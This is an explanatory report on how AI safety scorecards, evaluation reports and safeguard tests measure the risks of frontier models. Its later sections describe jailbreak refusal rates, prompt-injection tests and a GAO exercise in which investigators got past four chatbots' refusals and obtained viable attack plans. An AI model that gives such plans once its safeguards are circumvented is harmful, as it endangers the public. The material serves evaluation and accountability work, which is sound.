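### What the Transparency Index leaves out of "transparency"

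Of the 100 indicators in the Transparency Index, just ten are listed under risks and model safeguards. A few others also bear on safety, such as whether the company states what level of risk it would find unacceptable. The rest cover topics such as energy use, licensed data and the number of users. Because the index measures transparency in general, a company's total score is weak evidence of whether it publishes its safety tests.

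IBM earned nine of the ten points, the highest score here as well as overall. OpenAI and Anthropic earned seven each, Writer four, Google three and Meta one, while Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI earned none. Writer's total was still more than double OpenAI's, because OpenAI scored no more than three of the 34 points for what goes into a model. The ten points are therefore a better guide than the total to how openly companies report on danger.

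A developer can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the information the point covers. If it rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does. The researchers adopted this rule after talking to companies, and it's reasonable, since a developer can't publish a figure it doesn't have. But readers who see full marks for energy may expect to find one.

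The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because companies used their reports to release information that had not been public or would have been very hard to find. On 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that had written their own report earned a point.

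They also suggest that secretive companies are less likely to volunteer. To test this, they picked six indicators based on inherently public facts, such as whether anyone can download the model, so that writing a report would not affect the score. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The volunteers therefore seem more open by habit, but by a much smaller margin than their total scores suggest. This comparison is only a rough guide because it covers just six indicators and 13 companies.

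A company that publishes new facts in its report has become more transparent and deserves the points. But the total score doesn't distinguish a company's general openness from its willingness to spend several weeks on a questionnaire. The researchers acknowledge that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in. Of the six companies that did not write reports, they say Anthropic and DeepSeek engaged after seeing their draft scores, and those two finished with the highest scores of the six.

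Language and location may matter too. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search for documents from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the researchers concede that they could have missed material. They also concede that some indicators reflect American assumptions about how companies and governments deal with each other.

### What "risk assessment" and "information sharing" contain

The domain names in the AI Safety Index are more misleading. The institute says its risk assessment domain covers assessments that companies have carried out, not just promised, but its graders see mainly what companies publish. The evidence file for DeepSeek's V4 lists both biological and cyber risk as "Not Mentioned", and the company got an F. If DeepSeek did evaluate its models privately, as the South China Morning Post's sources said, the F is fair given the public evidence but poorly describes what the company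 did.

The ten indicators under information sharing also don't measure whether a company published safety results for a particular model. Two cover technical documents, namely the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything) and the specification of how the model should behave. Others cover reporting to the G7 group of wealthy democracies, reporting serious incidents, and whether company leaders speak publicly about extreme risks. Four cover whether a company has signed or supported the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, the Seoul commitments, AI safety legislation, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

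The tenth indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

The survey indicator is defensible because the institute publishes the completed surveys, which include some information unavailable anywhere else. But a company can benefit twice from answering, since its answers also serve as evidence in other domains. All five companies that answered ranked above all four that did not. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have given the graders more to reward. Both are probably true to some extent, as with the Transparency Index's company-written reports.

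Endorsing the Superintelligence Statement is separate from sharing information, since a company can publish all its tests and still oppose the ban the statement calls for. The institute organised the statement, so it is grading companies on whether they support one of its own campaigns. A heading such as "public positions" would be more accurate. The detailed grading sheets use a broader title that fits better, "Information Sharing and Public Messaging", but the summary table that most people will see shortens it to "Information Sharing".

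The exact effect of this on the results is unknown because the graders chose their own weights. If they had weighted the ten indicators equally, the difference between an A and an F on one of them would have changed a company's overall score by about 0.07. Such a change could reverse the order of Z.ai, which answered the survey, and Alibaba, which did not, because their scores differ by only 0.01. It could also raise xAI from an F to a D-, but it would not bring OpenAI level with Anthropic.

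Some of the indicators are also harder for Chinese companies to satisfy. The institute notes in its sheet that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not based in a G7 country, and none of the three had taken a public position on the European code. To compensate, the institute gave its graders a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. Companies can also sign commitments without fulfilling them. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published the safety framework it had promised by the time of grading. The graders could see this in the sheet and were free to discount the signatures.

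It is unclear whether the Index measures safety. Only one of its six domains, current harms, deals mainly with how products behave, and it uses benchmark scores and records of serious incidents. The institute calls benchmark performance "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture" and says its reliance on benchmarks probably understates the harm. The other domains cover policies, published tests, research and public conduct. These should make a company's products safer, but nobody has shown that a company with a B in governance causes less harm than one with a D.

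Judgments about the future also have a large effect on the scores. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall score, and no company did better than D+ on it. The institute includes it because leading governance frameworks don't address it and prominent researchers consider it urgent. Someone who thinks superintelligence is remote, as Mistral's leaders appear to, would leave existential safety out. Anthropic's overall grade would then rise from C+ to B-, but the top three would stay in the same order.

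The institute acknowledges most of these problems. It says that outsiders struggle to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, that the graders' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. For example, it could not check Anthropic's survey answer that the company had put most of its safety framework into effect. Companies can use the survey to make their case before they are graded, but the published method describes no later stage for contesting a grade. This is a disadvantage compared with the Transparency Index, where companies' corrections changed many scores.

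### DeepSeek under both indexes

Eight companies appear in both indexes. Ranking them against each other, without the companies that appear in only one, gives this comparison:

| Company | Transparency Index score | Rank | AI Safety Index score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 |
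| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 |

The same three companies lead both lists, which is somewhat reassuring because the two teams asked different questions and used different scoring methods. DeepSeek's rank changes most, from fourth to seventh.

Much of the difference comes from what the two scorecards measure. DeepSeek's entry in the Transparency Index was R1, a model that anyone can download and whose design the company described in detail. It earned three of the four points for basic information about the model and four of the nine for computing power, where OpenAI and Anthropic earned none. The Future of Life Institute has no indicators for any of this. Its graders wanted dangerous capability tests, a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and as of June 2026 DeepSeek had published none of them.

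Timing also explains some of the difference. On the ten indicators for risks and safeguards in the 2025 Transparency Index, DeepSeek earned two points and Meta one, so a narrower focus on safety would not by itself have put Meta ahead. But the researchers scored Meta on Llama 4. By the time the institute's experts graded it a year later, Meta had released Muse Spark with a long report on biological, chemical and cyber risks. Unlike DeepSeek, it had also answered the institute's survey.

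DeepSeek's fourth place was also precarious, because it led Meta by only one point. The scorers initially disagreed on about ten indicators per company, and a different decision on just one of them could have tied the two companies.

DeepSeek's policy on serious risks, published around the start of December 2026, will probably affect the two rankings very differently. The AI Safety Index has a whole domain for safety frameworks, in which DeepSeek got an F for having none. In the Transparency Index, DeepSeek's most obvious gain would be the one point for stating what level of risk it considers unacceptable.

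## Whether outsiders can check the testing methods

A company can earn credit on a scorecard for publishing a safety test that nobody else could check. It might publish only the result, such as a score of 60% on a virology test. It might also describe the method, including what the questions were like, how staff prompted the model and how they graded the answers. Or it might publish enough for someone else to repeat the test, which usually means the questions themselves, the code and the exact settings.

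A reader who sees only a score has to take the company's word for what it means. A reader who knows the method can look for flaws in it, and someone who repeats the test may catch mistakes that the company missed, such as the faulty set-up behind OpenAI's first health scores for Astra. But repeating a bad test will produce the same misleading result. Even a very detailed report may not let outsiders check the result if the company tested an unreleased version of the model, such as a helpful-only version.

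Some developers publish little beyond the score. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report tests, designed a short standard summary, and tried to fill it in for three models. Their summary for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, lists scores on 11 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). It gives the metric, or what the score counted, for only five of them and lists no safety tests.

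### How attempts and elicitation change a score

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what the tasks were, preferably with a typical example, and how the testers scored them. The reader also needs to know what prompts and tools the model had, how many attempts it got, and how well people do on the same test. The company should also say what result would have changed its decision, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the test influenced the release.

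The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test result. Suppose a model tries 100 hacking tasks and has a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt. With one attempt per task, it will score about 10%. With ten attempts, and credit for any success, the same model will score about 65%, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A reader who sees only the 10% score may think the model is harmless.

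A reader can't work out a model's score for one number of attempts per task from its score for another. If the model always solves ten of the 100 tasks and never solves the other 90, it will score 10% however many attempts it gets. Only the company knows whether its model is like this or would score higher with more attempts, unless it publishes results for different numbers of attempts.

The right way to score repeated attempts depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack has worked and can keep trying until one does, so it makes sense that OpenAI gave Astra full marks on ExploitBench if any of five attempts succeeded. Someone following a laboratory procedure may not discover for weeks that one step was wrong, so a model that gives the right procedure one time in ten is much less useful to them.

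Other parts of elicitation matter as much. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, gave language models better tools and repeated attempts on a set of hacking tests designed by Meta. On one group of tests the best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Anyone relying on the earlier score would have badly underestimated what existing models could do.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) uses an invented model to show how test conditions could affect a decision about biological weapons. The model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra software, a longer time limit and the best of five answers. In another invented example from the paper, a company decides in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. By that rule, the model would pass under standard conditions but need more testing under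 the others. A company that published only the 47.3% would be reporting the score accurately, but readers could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to measure how often this information is missing. They combined results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers into one database. By 4 June 2026 it held 101,955 results contributed by 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

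The researchers grouped the results into 50,461 entries, one for each combination of model, benchmark and metric. They then checked each entry for a few settings needed to rerun the test. For most tests, they looked only for the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests in which the model carries out a task over many steps, they also looked for the software around the model, the test plan and the limits on the model's work.

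At least one test setting was missing from 96.5% of entries. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No entry for a multi-step test included the plan or the limits.

Almost no entries met even this low standard. An entry could include both basic settings and still omit the prompt, so the share of results that an outsider could repeat may be even lower than 3.5%. But a missing setting isn't always a problem. Users can't choose the temperature for some recent reasoning models, and a small change in the maximum length often makes no difference.

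A developer may also have published a setting that is missing from the database, for instance in an appendix that nobody copied across. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is incomplete and that the results it includes probably differ from those it leaves out. The audit is therefore better evidence of what people find in public collections of scores than of everything companies have disclosed.

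The same caution applies to the comparison between developers and outsiders. The database had results from both for only 180 pairs of model and benchmark, out of nearly 50,000. On average, the developers' entries for those pairs included 0.0% of the basic settings, and the outsiders' included 16.6%. Both figures are low. Outsiders often use standard testing software that records settings automatically, which probably explains part of the difference.

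Another headline result, a median documentation score of 10.7%, is a poor measure of how well creators documented their benchmarks. The researchers scored each benchmark on how fully its documentation covered 28 fields, so the median equals three fields. But they had detailed documentation cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and the fields in those cards make up much of the score. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, those with a card scored 93% and the rest 11%. The median is low mainly because most benchmarks had no card.

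Outsiders can also check a score by comparing it with someone else's, but there is rarely a second score to compare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. That party was often an outsider, so a smaller share of scores depends on the developer's word. For GPT-5, outsiders supplied 186 of the 213 results.

When two organisations did report the same thing, their scores often differed, and a reader who had seen only one score would have had no reason to suspect a problem. In 94 of 181 cases where the researchers could compare scores on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's full range. GPT-5's results on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. For Llama 3.2, a Meta model, one organisation reported 20.9% on a general knowledge and reasoning test and another reported 61.8%.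 Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

These totals cover every subject from law to software engineering, so the 96.5% is not a rate for safety tests, which are only one of the 18 categories that Reuel and colleagues used. They found that developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety results, compared with 15.1% of results for multi-step tasks. The safety figure mostly covers public benchmarks that anybody can run. The tests a company uses to decide how to handle a dangerous model are often private, like OpenAI's set of 20 recent browser flaws, and would appear in the database only if someone had contributed the results.

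### Which companies' risk tests outsiders can repeat

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a narrower check on individual companies. For its 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues applied their rule on public code and prompts separately to tests of a model's abilities, its risks, and the mitigations the company trained into it.

| Company | Published risk tests at release | Outsiders could repeat its risk tests | Outsiders could repeat its capability tests | Published how well its mitigations worked |
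|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, Writer, xAI | No | No | No | No |

IBM was the only one of the 13 companies with a risk test that outsiders could repeat. Its Granite model is also free to download, so they can run the test on the same model IBM used. Outsiders would depend on OpenAI for access to the right version of o3, the model it submitted to the Index, even if the company published the code for a test. None of the 13 companies published enough for anyone to repeat its tests of mitigations.

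None of them disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their test questions either. Even if outsiders can reproduce a test, rerunning it won't reveal this overlap, because a model that has memorised the answers will get the same high score again. OpenAI's second set of browser flaws was therefore more useful than a perfectly reproducible rerun of ExploitBench would have been.

A rule that requires public code and prompts is clear and easy to apply. But a company that explains its method in detail and withholds only the dangerous questions gets the same "no" as one that publishes only a score. A standard that allows partial credit would be fairer for tests on biological and chemical weapons, where there are good reasons to withhold some material.

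### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues proposed such a standard in August 2025. The team came from several organisations that study or test AI models, including METR and SecureBio, and consulted 23 experts from government, academia, non-profits and AI companies. Their standard, STREAM, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. A report that met all of them would tell the reader the following:

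- what the test has to do with a real threat, including the ability it measures and the kind of attacker the company has in mind, which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and an example question with an answer (3 criteria)
- how the company built and graded the test, including the number of questions, the format and scoring of the answers, and how it wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded the answers, the report covers who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, the report names it, describes its instructions and says whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another model (9)
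- how the company brought out the model's abilities, including the exact version it tested, which safeguards were on and whether testers tried to get round them, and the prompts, tools, training and computing limits they used (3)
- how the model performed, including its average or best score, the margin of error and number of runs, and any results under other conditions, such as with fewer safeguards (3)
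- how people performed on the same test, including who they were and how the company recruited them, their scores, and the time, resources and incentives they had. If nobody took the test, the company explains why and offers another comparison (5)
- how the company interpreted the results, including its conclusion about the risk, the evidence that would have changed it, the improvement it expects in the near future, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements (5)

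Some of these criteria are alternatives, so a single test will normally have to meet between 19 and 23 of the 28. For instance, a multiple-choice test needs no graders, and a company that has human scores doesn't need to explain their absence.

Several criteria address problems that readers might overlook. Model graders tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, so a company that uses its own model to grade itself should compare the grades with those of human experts. Another criterion covers incentives for the experts who take the test, because if they are badly paid or rushed, they will score poorly, and the model will look more dangerous by comparison than it is.

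The criterion about which scores matter is probably the most important. Failing an easy test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model that fails it would surely fail at the real task. A high score on the same test is much weaker evidence, because the model may know the textbook answers without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to say in advance which of these conclusions a test can support, so that nobody can change the interpretation after seeing the score.

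The grading system awards one point for each criterion a report fully satisfies, half a point for meeting a stated minimum and nothing otherwise. Information counts only if it is in the model report itself. For example, a company that uses a public benchmark has to repeat the human scores from the original research paper to get credit for them. The rule is strict, but readers shouldn't have to search several documents to find out what one number means.

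A company can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. This handles secrecy much better than a yes-or-no rule, but it depends on having a suitable outsider willing to read the material and sign a statement.

Like the indexes, STREAM can't distinguish a good test from a bad one that is thoroughly described, although readers of a full report could. Some omissions would also be hard to catch, because companies have to mention unusual features of a test only if there are any, and an outsider may not know that there were.

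The STREAM standard is useful as a description of what a good report contains, but it has produced much less evidence about how real companies perform, and it does not measure how many of them produce good reports. Five people used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, but they did this to test whether different readers would score consistently, and the team then rewrote the unclear parts of the standard. The graded report that the paper uses as an illustration is made up.

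OpenAI's account of ExploitBench can be roughly compared with STREAM's criteria. ExploitBench is a cybersecurity test and so falls outside STREAM's formal scope, though McCaslin and colleagues expect that the standard would be easy to extend. OpenAI gave the number of flaws, the number of attempts and the scoring rules, and explained why it didn't fully trust the perfect score. It would do less well on stating what evidence could have changed its conclusion. Its framework defines the Critical level in words, so a reader can't tell what lower score on ExploitBench or the newer flaws would have left Astra at the High level.

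### Whether the results support the conclusion

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, argued that even the leading developers were failing to show how their test results supported their claims. His essay, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, drew on the reports for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

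Stein-Perlman pointed out that the companies were using test results to support a claim that a model was not too dangerous to release with its existing safeguards. But models scored well on many tests of dangerous abilities, and the companies mostly didn't explain why a model could do so and still lack the ability, or what result would have changed their minds. He also believed that the companies did a poor job of eliciting the models' abilities, so the real abilities were probably greater than the scores suggested, and that the reports gave too little detail for outsiders to tell by how much.

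The biological tests were his clearest examples. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several of them, yet OpenAI concluded that the model was close to, but still below, its High threshold. Google gave Gemini's scores on a set of multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests, but it mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests led it to conclude that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern.

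Stein-Perlman was right that these conclusions didn't follow from the published results, though they could still have been true. Troubleshooting questions are easier than laboratory work, and a company might reasonably believe that a model could beat experts at the questions without being much help to a terrorist. But the argument then depended mostly on that belief, and the companies should have stated and defended it.

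A report that gives little detail can have reasonable explanations. Developers know far more about their models and tests than anyone else, so their overall judgment may be sound even when they explain it badly. They may also have evidence from experts that they cannot publish in full, and McCaslin and colleagues note that staff often write model reports under severe time pressure. But readers who accept these explanations have to trust the company, and publishing the tests was meant to make that less necessary.

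The developers' most convincing answer was to stop relying on the disputed claim. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it could no longer rule out the dangerous biological ability and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. In July, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway. A company that assumes its model may be dangerous doesn't need to prove that the model is harmless, but it still has to show that the safeguards work, and it will face the original problem again at the next threshold.

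Anthropic had to argue that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher biological threshold. Its report explains why more fully than the 2025 reports did, so readers can dispute the reasoning. But the middling ratings that biologists gave the model are hard to interpret on their own, and nobody outside the company can rerun the biologists' conversations because they used an unreleased version.

### Publishing only the best scores

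A report can describe one test accurately and still mislead if the company ran the test several times and published only the result it liked. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model, each with an even chance of answering any of 100 questions correctly. Every version has a true score of 50%, but the measured scores will vary by luck around that figure with a standard deviation of five points, since √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

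The highest of ten such scores will on average be nearly 58%, about 1.54 standard deviations above the true score. The chance that at least one version will score 60% or more is about one in four. If the company publishes only the best score, the model will on average seem almost eight points better than it is. A longer test reduces this exaggeration, to an average of about two and a half points with 1,000 questions.

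The best-known evidence of this practice concerns popularity rather than safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site uses the votes to rate each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some large companies test many versions privately and withhold the weaker results. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings 17 points apart. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site.

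They also complained that the large companies received much more of the site's data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Companies can train on the data to make their models better at winning votes on the site, which doesn't necessarily make them better in general.

LMArena, which ran the site, replied that private testing was a publicly announced policy, open to all developers, and helped them find the version people liked best. It also disputed some of the study's figures. Its strongest point was that a public rating depends on new votes cast after the model's release. Any luck that helped a version win the private contest should then fade, just as the company's winning version in the example would fall back towards 50% on new questions. And if one version really is better than the others,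 releasing it isn't misleading.

A rough calculation supports LMArena on the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes per version, luck would typically move a rating by about six points, so the best of ten equally good versions would be rated only about ten points too high. That could change a model's place in a close ranking, but it wouldn't put a poor model among the leaders.

The reply works only if the company releases the version that won. In April 2025 Meta advertised Llama 4 with the rating of an experimental version that had been tuned for conversation and had reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. Meta had disclosed that the advertised version was experimental, but many readers understandably assumed the rating applied to the model they could use. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy the way LMArena expected, and changed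 its rules.

A company has the opposite incentive with tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score makes the model easier to release. The lowest of the ten scores in the example would average about 42%. A company could also get a low score by testing only with safeguards on, or by choosing an early version of the model. McCaslin and colleagues mention the Chatbot Arena findings as a warning of what might happen with safety tests in future, but they don't accuse any developer of doing this. There is nothing wrong with testing many versions, as Anthropic does during training, but readers need to know how many versions the company tested and how it chose the score it published.

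Companies can also be selective about which subjects they report on. The 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field, found that almost all the leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few do so for responsible AI benchmarks, which cover topics such as bias, truthfulness and harmful answers. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies they studied published capability tests and only four published risk tests at release. They suggest this is because good capability scores help sell a model, while evidence of its risks could help someone sue.

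A developer that skips the standard responsible-AI benchmarks may still run its own safety tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic do extensively. Some of these private tests are probably better than the public ones. But when each company designs its own test, customers can't compare the results, and a lower rate of harmful answers in one report may only mean that the company asked easier questions.

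## What counts as evidence that safeguards work

A company that says its model has strong safeguards might mean that they exist, that they are switched on for users, that someone has tested them, or that they withstand determined attempts to get around them. The company can easily prove that the safeguards exist and leave readers to assume that they also withstand such attempts.

The word "safeguard" also covers very different measures. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI policy think tank GovAI, lists filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, and restricting who gets access. It also includes evaluation before release, which helps a developer decide whether to release a model and how to design the other safeguards.

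### Four claims about one safeguard

A developer's own description is usually good enough evidence that a safeguard exists. Few companies would invent one, since their staff could expose the lie. But the description must be specific, because a phrase like "multiple layers of protection" could describe almost any product.

Establishing that the safeguard is on is harder, because the same model may have different protections in a chatbot, in other companies' software that connects to it directly, and inside the developer's own offices. A reader needs to know which products and accounts the safeguard covers, and since when. An outsider can check some of this by using the product.

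Evidence from a test consists of the result and enough detail about the method to interpret it, including what the testers asked for, which safeguards were on and what counted as a failure. Even then, the test may have been easy. A model can pass a test by refusing every blunt request for a bomb recipe, but a serious attacker would try another approach after the first refusal.

Showing that a safeguard holds requires skilled people to attack the version that customers use, change their approach when an attack fails, and report how long they took to get through or how often they succeeded. No safeguard is likely to survive such attacks indefinitely. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, warned in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. A company's claim that its safeguard holds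 therefore means little unless the company also reports who attacked it and how long it held.

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra describes one safeguard clearly enough to check it against all four claims. OpenAI says it trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks, which is a specific description. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and that difference would be hard to explain if the training had not happened. The training is part of the model, so an ordinary customer can't receive Astra without it. However, OpenAI planned to give some security specialists wider use of Astra's cyber abilities, so what the model refuses may depend on the customer.

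The same 91.5% refusal rate is evidence that the model was tested, but only with the outer layers off. It is much weaker evidence that the safeguard holds. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of avoiding a refusal, an attacker would have about an even chance of doing so at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless, but a real attacker can also invent prompts that were not in OpenAI's set. The outer layers would presumably catch some of what got through, but a test without them can't show how much.

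Gray Swan's test of Astra with safeguards on doesn't fill this gap. Its attacks hid instructions in material the model was reading, so they show how easily an outsider could hijack Astra while it worked for an honest user, not how Astra responds when a dishonest user asks for help.

### Tests with safeguards off and on

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it could do for someone who got past them, or who stole the model and removed them, while testing with them on shows how much of that ability an ordinary user can reach. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 10% of questions about weapons with its safeguards on. If it would answer 12% with them off, the safeguards are blocking very little, because the model can't usefully answer most of the questions anyway. If it would answer 80%, the safeguards are blocking most of the useful answers it could give, and a single reliable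 jailbreak would be serious. If a company publishes only the 10% figure, readers can't tell which of these cases applies to its model.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued on these grounds that developers should publish both kinds of result. The researchers, from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, criticised most companies for reporting only one. OpenAI had given both for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and had not reported how the models behaved with safeguards on. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 left out results with safeguards off. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1's effect on dangerous abilities, Alibaba published only basic results with safeguards on, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. Part of this survey was out of date when it appeared in July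 2025, since it described OpenAI's report on o3 as still to come.

To show why both results matter, the researchers tested four models that were well known at the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they instead used WMDP-Chem, a set of chemistry questions that could be relevant to weapons but are mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

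| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

On knowledge alone, GPT-4o looked no worse than o1. The researchers were worried because it combined knowledge of chemistry with the worst compliance rate of the four models. That compliance rate would have mattered less in a model that knew little chemistry.

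The experiment is now dated, and it was modest even in 2025. Bowen and colleagues counted a model's knowledge as high above 60% and its compliance as high above 20%, and acknowledged that both thresholds were arbitrary. They estimated knowledge from released models' answers to mild questions, so they could have missed knowledge that the models withheld. A model can also comply with a request and get the chemistry wrong. The experiment is a much stronger argument for publishing separate knowledge and compliance scores than for any conclusion about how dangerous GPT-4o was.

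If a company publishes a high score from a test with safeguards off, attackers might learn which model is worth breaking. The researchers therefore set a lower minimum, which required a company to say only whether a model had crossed a danger threshold fixed in advance. They still encouraged companies to publish the raw scores, and wanted government institutes to run their own tests of the unprotected models under strict security.

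Some current reports come much closer to what the independent studies asked for. OpenAI reported Astra's score on laboratory problems with and without an adjustment for refusals, published the jailbreak results, and included outside tests with classifiers off and with safeguards on. But the jailbreak requests, laboratory questions and hidden instructions are different tasks, so a reader can't subtract one score from another to find out how much protection the safeguards add. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run the same set of dangerous tasks twice, once with every safeguard on and once with every safeguard off.

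Anthropic now describes the unprotected version more clearly. It admitted that even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused, so readers can allow for that, which they couldn't do when the description was just "low-refusal". The leading Chinese developers were much further behind when SemiAnalysis finished its count in September 2026. Without public tests of the main dangerous abilities, readers had little idea what the safeguards on those companies' frontier models needed to stop.

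The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index credited only three of 13 companies, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, with publishing how well their mitigations worked. It credited none with letting outsiders repeat the test. The scores are a year old and cover models from the spring of 2025. They show that customers of the other ten companies had no published measure of the safeguards' effect, but not that those safeguards worked any worse.

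### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

Outsiders can learn more about whether safeguards hold by trying to misuse a product themselves. In the spring of 2026, GAO did this without telling the companies, using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which it had identified as the four most-used platforms. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for the study. GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November.

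GAO randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. In under 12 hours, each of the four gave investigators information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. All four suggested methods and locations, and three suggested when to act.

Every platform's safeguards also responded at some point by refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got past them with what GAO calls common techniques, which it did not publish. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's summary of the full report, adds that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. The investigators succeeded only after adapting to each platform's answers. Their prepared prompts, taken from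 published research, had failed on all four platforms, so a tester who used only those prompts would have reported that the safeguards worked.

GAO checked the plans by doing research, visiting suggested sites and interviewing experts, including the commander of a city bomb squad. It built no device and did not verify every step. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that GAO also found mistakes. One plan put roads in the wrong place, and in another, high walls would have made the targets hard to see. According to Brinsa, GAO called information viable if a person could probably carry out plans made with it. An attack could still have failed because of traffic, weather or the police.

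ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) points out that GAO tested each platform only once. One successful attempt to get around a safeguard proves that it can fail, but doesn't show how often. GAO also did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so nobody can use the results to rank the companies.

The tests also do not measure how much the platforms added to what an attacker could have found elsewhere. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, and says the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. But its investigators did not have a second group plan the same attacks using only a search engine, so the time saved is GAO's plausible judgment rather than a measurement.

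All four companies replied. Anthropic accepted that a persistent user can trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and said it took the finding seriously, but said it could not verify GAO's results. It also disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), and said it designs safeguards on the assumption that any one of them can be defeated. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, said it was working to improve safety with each release. According to Brinsa, it also told GAO that its moderation differs by account type, so the results may not apply to all Grok users.

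Each company said it had improved its products since the spring. That is probably true, given how often they release new models, but saying that better safeguards exist doesn't show that they work. Someone would have to repeat GAO's tests on the current products to find that out.

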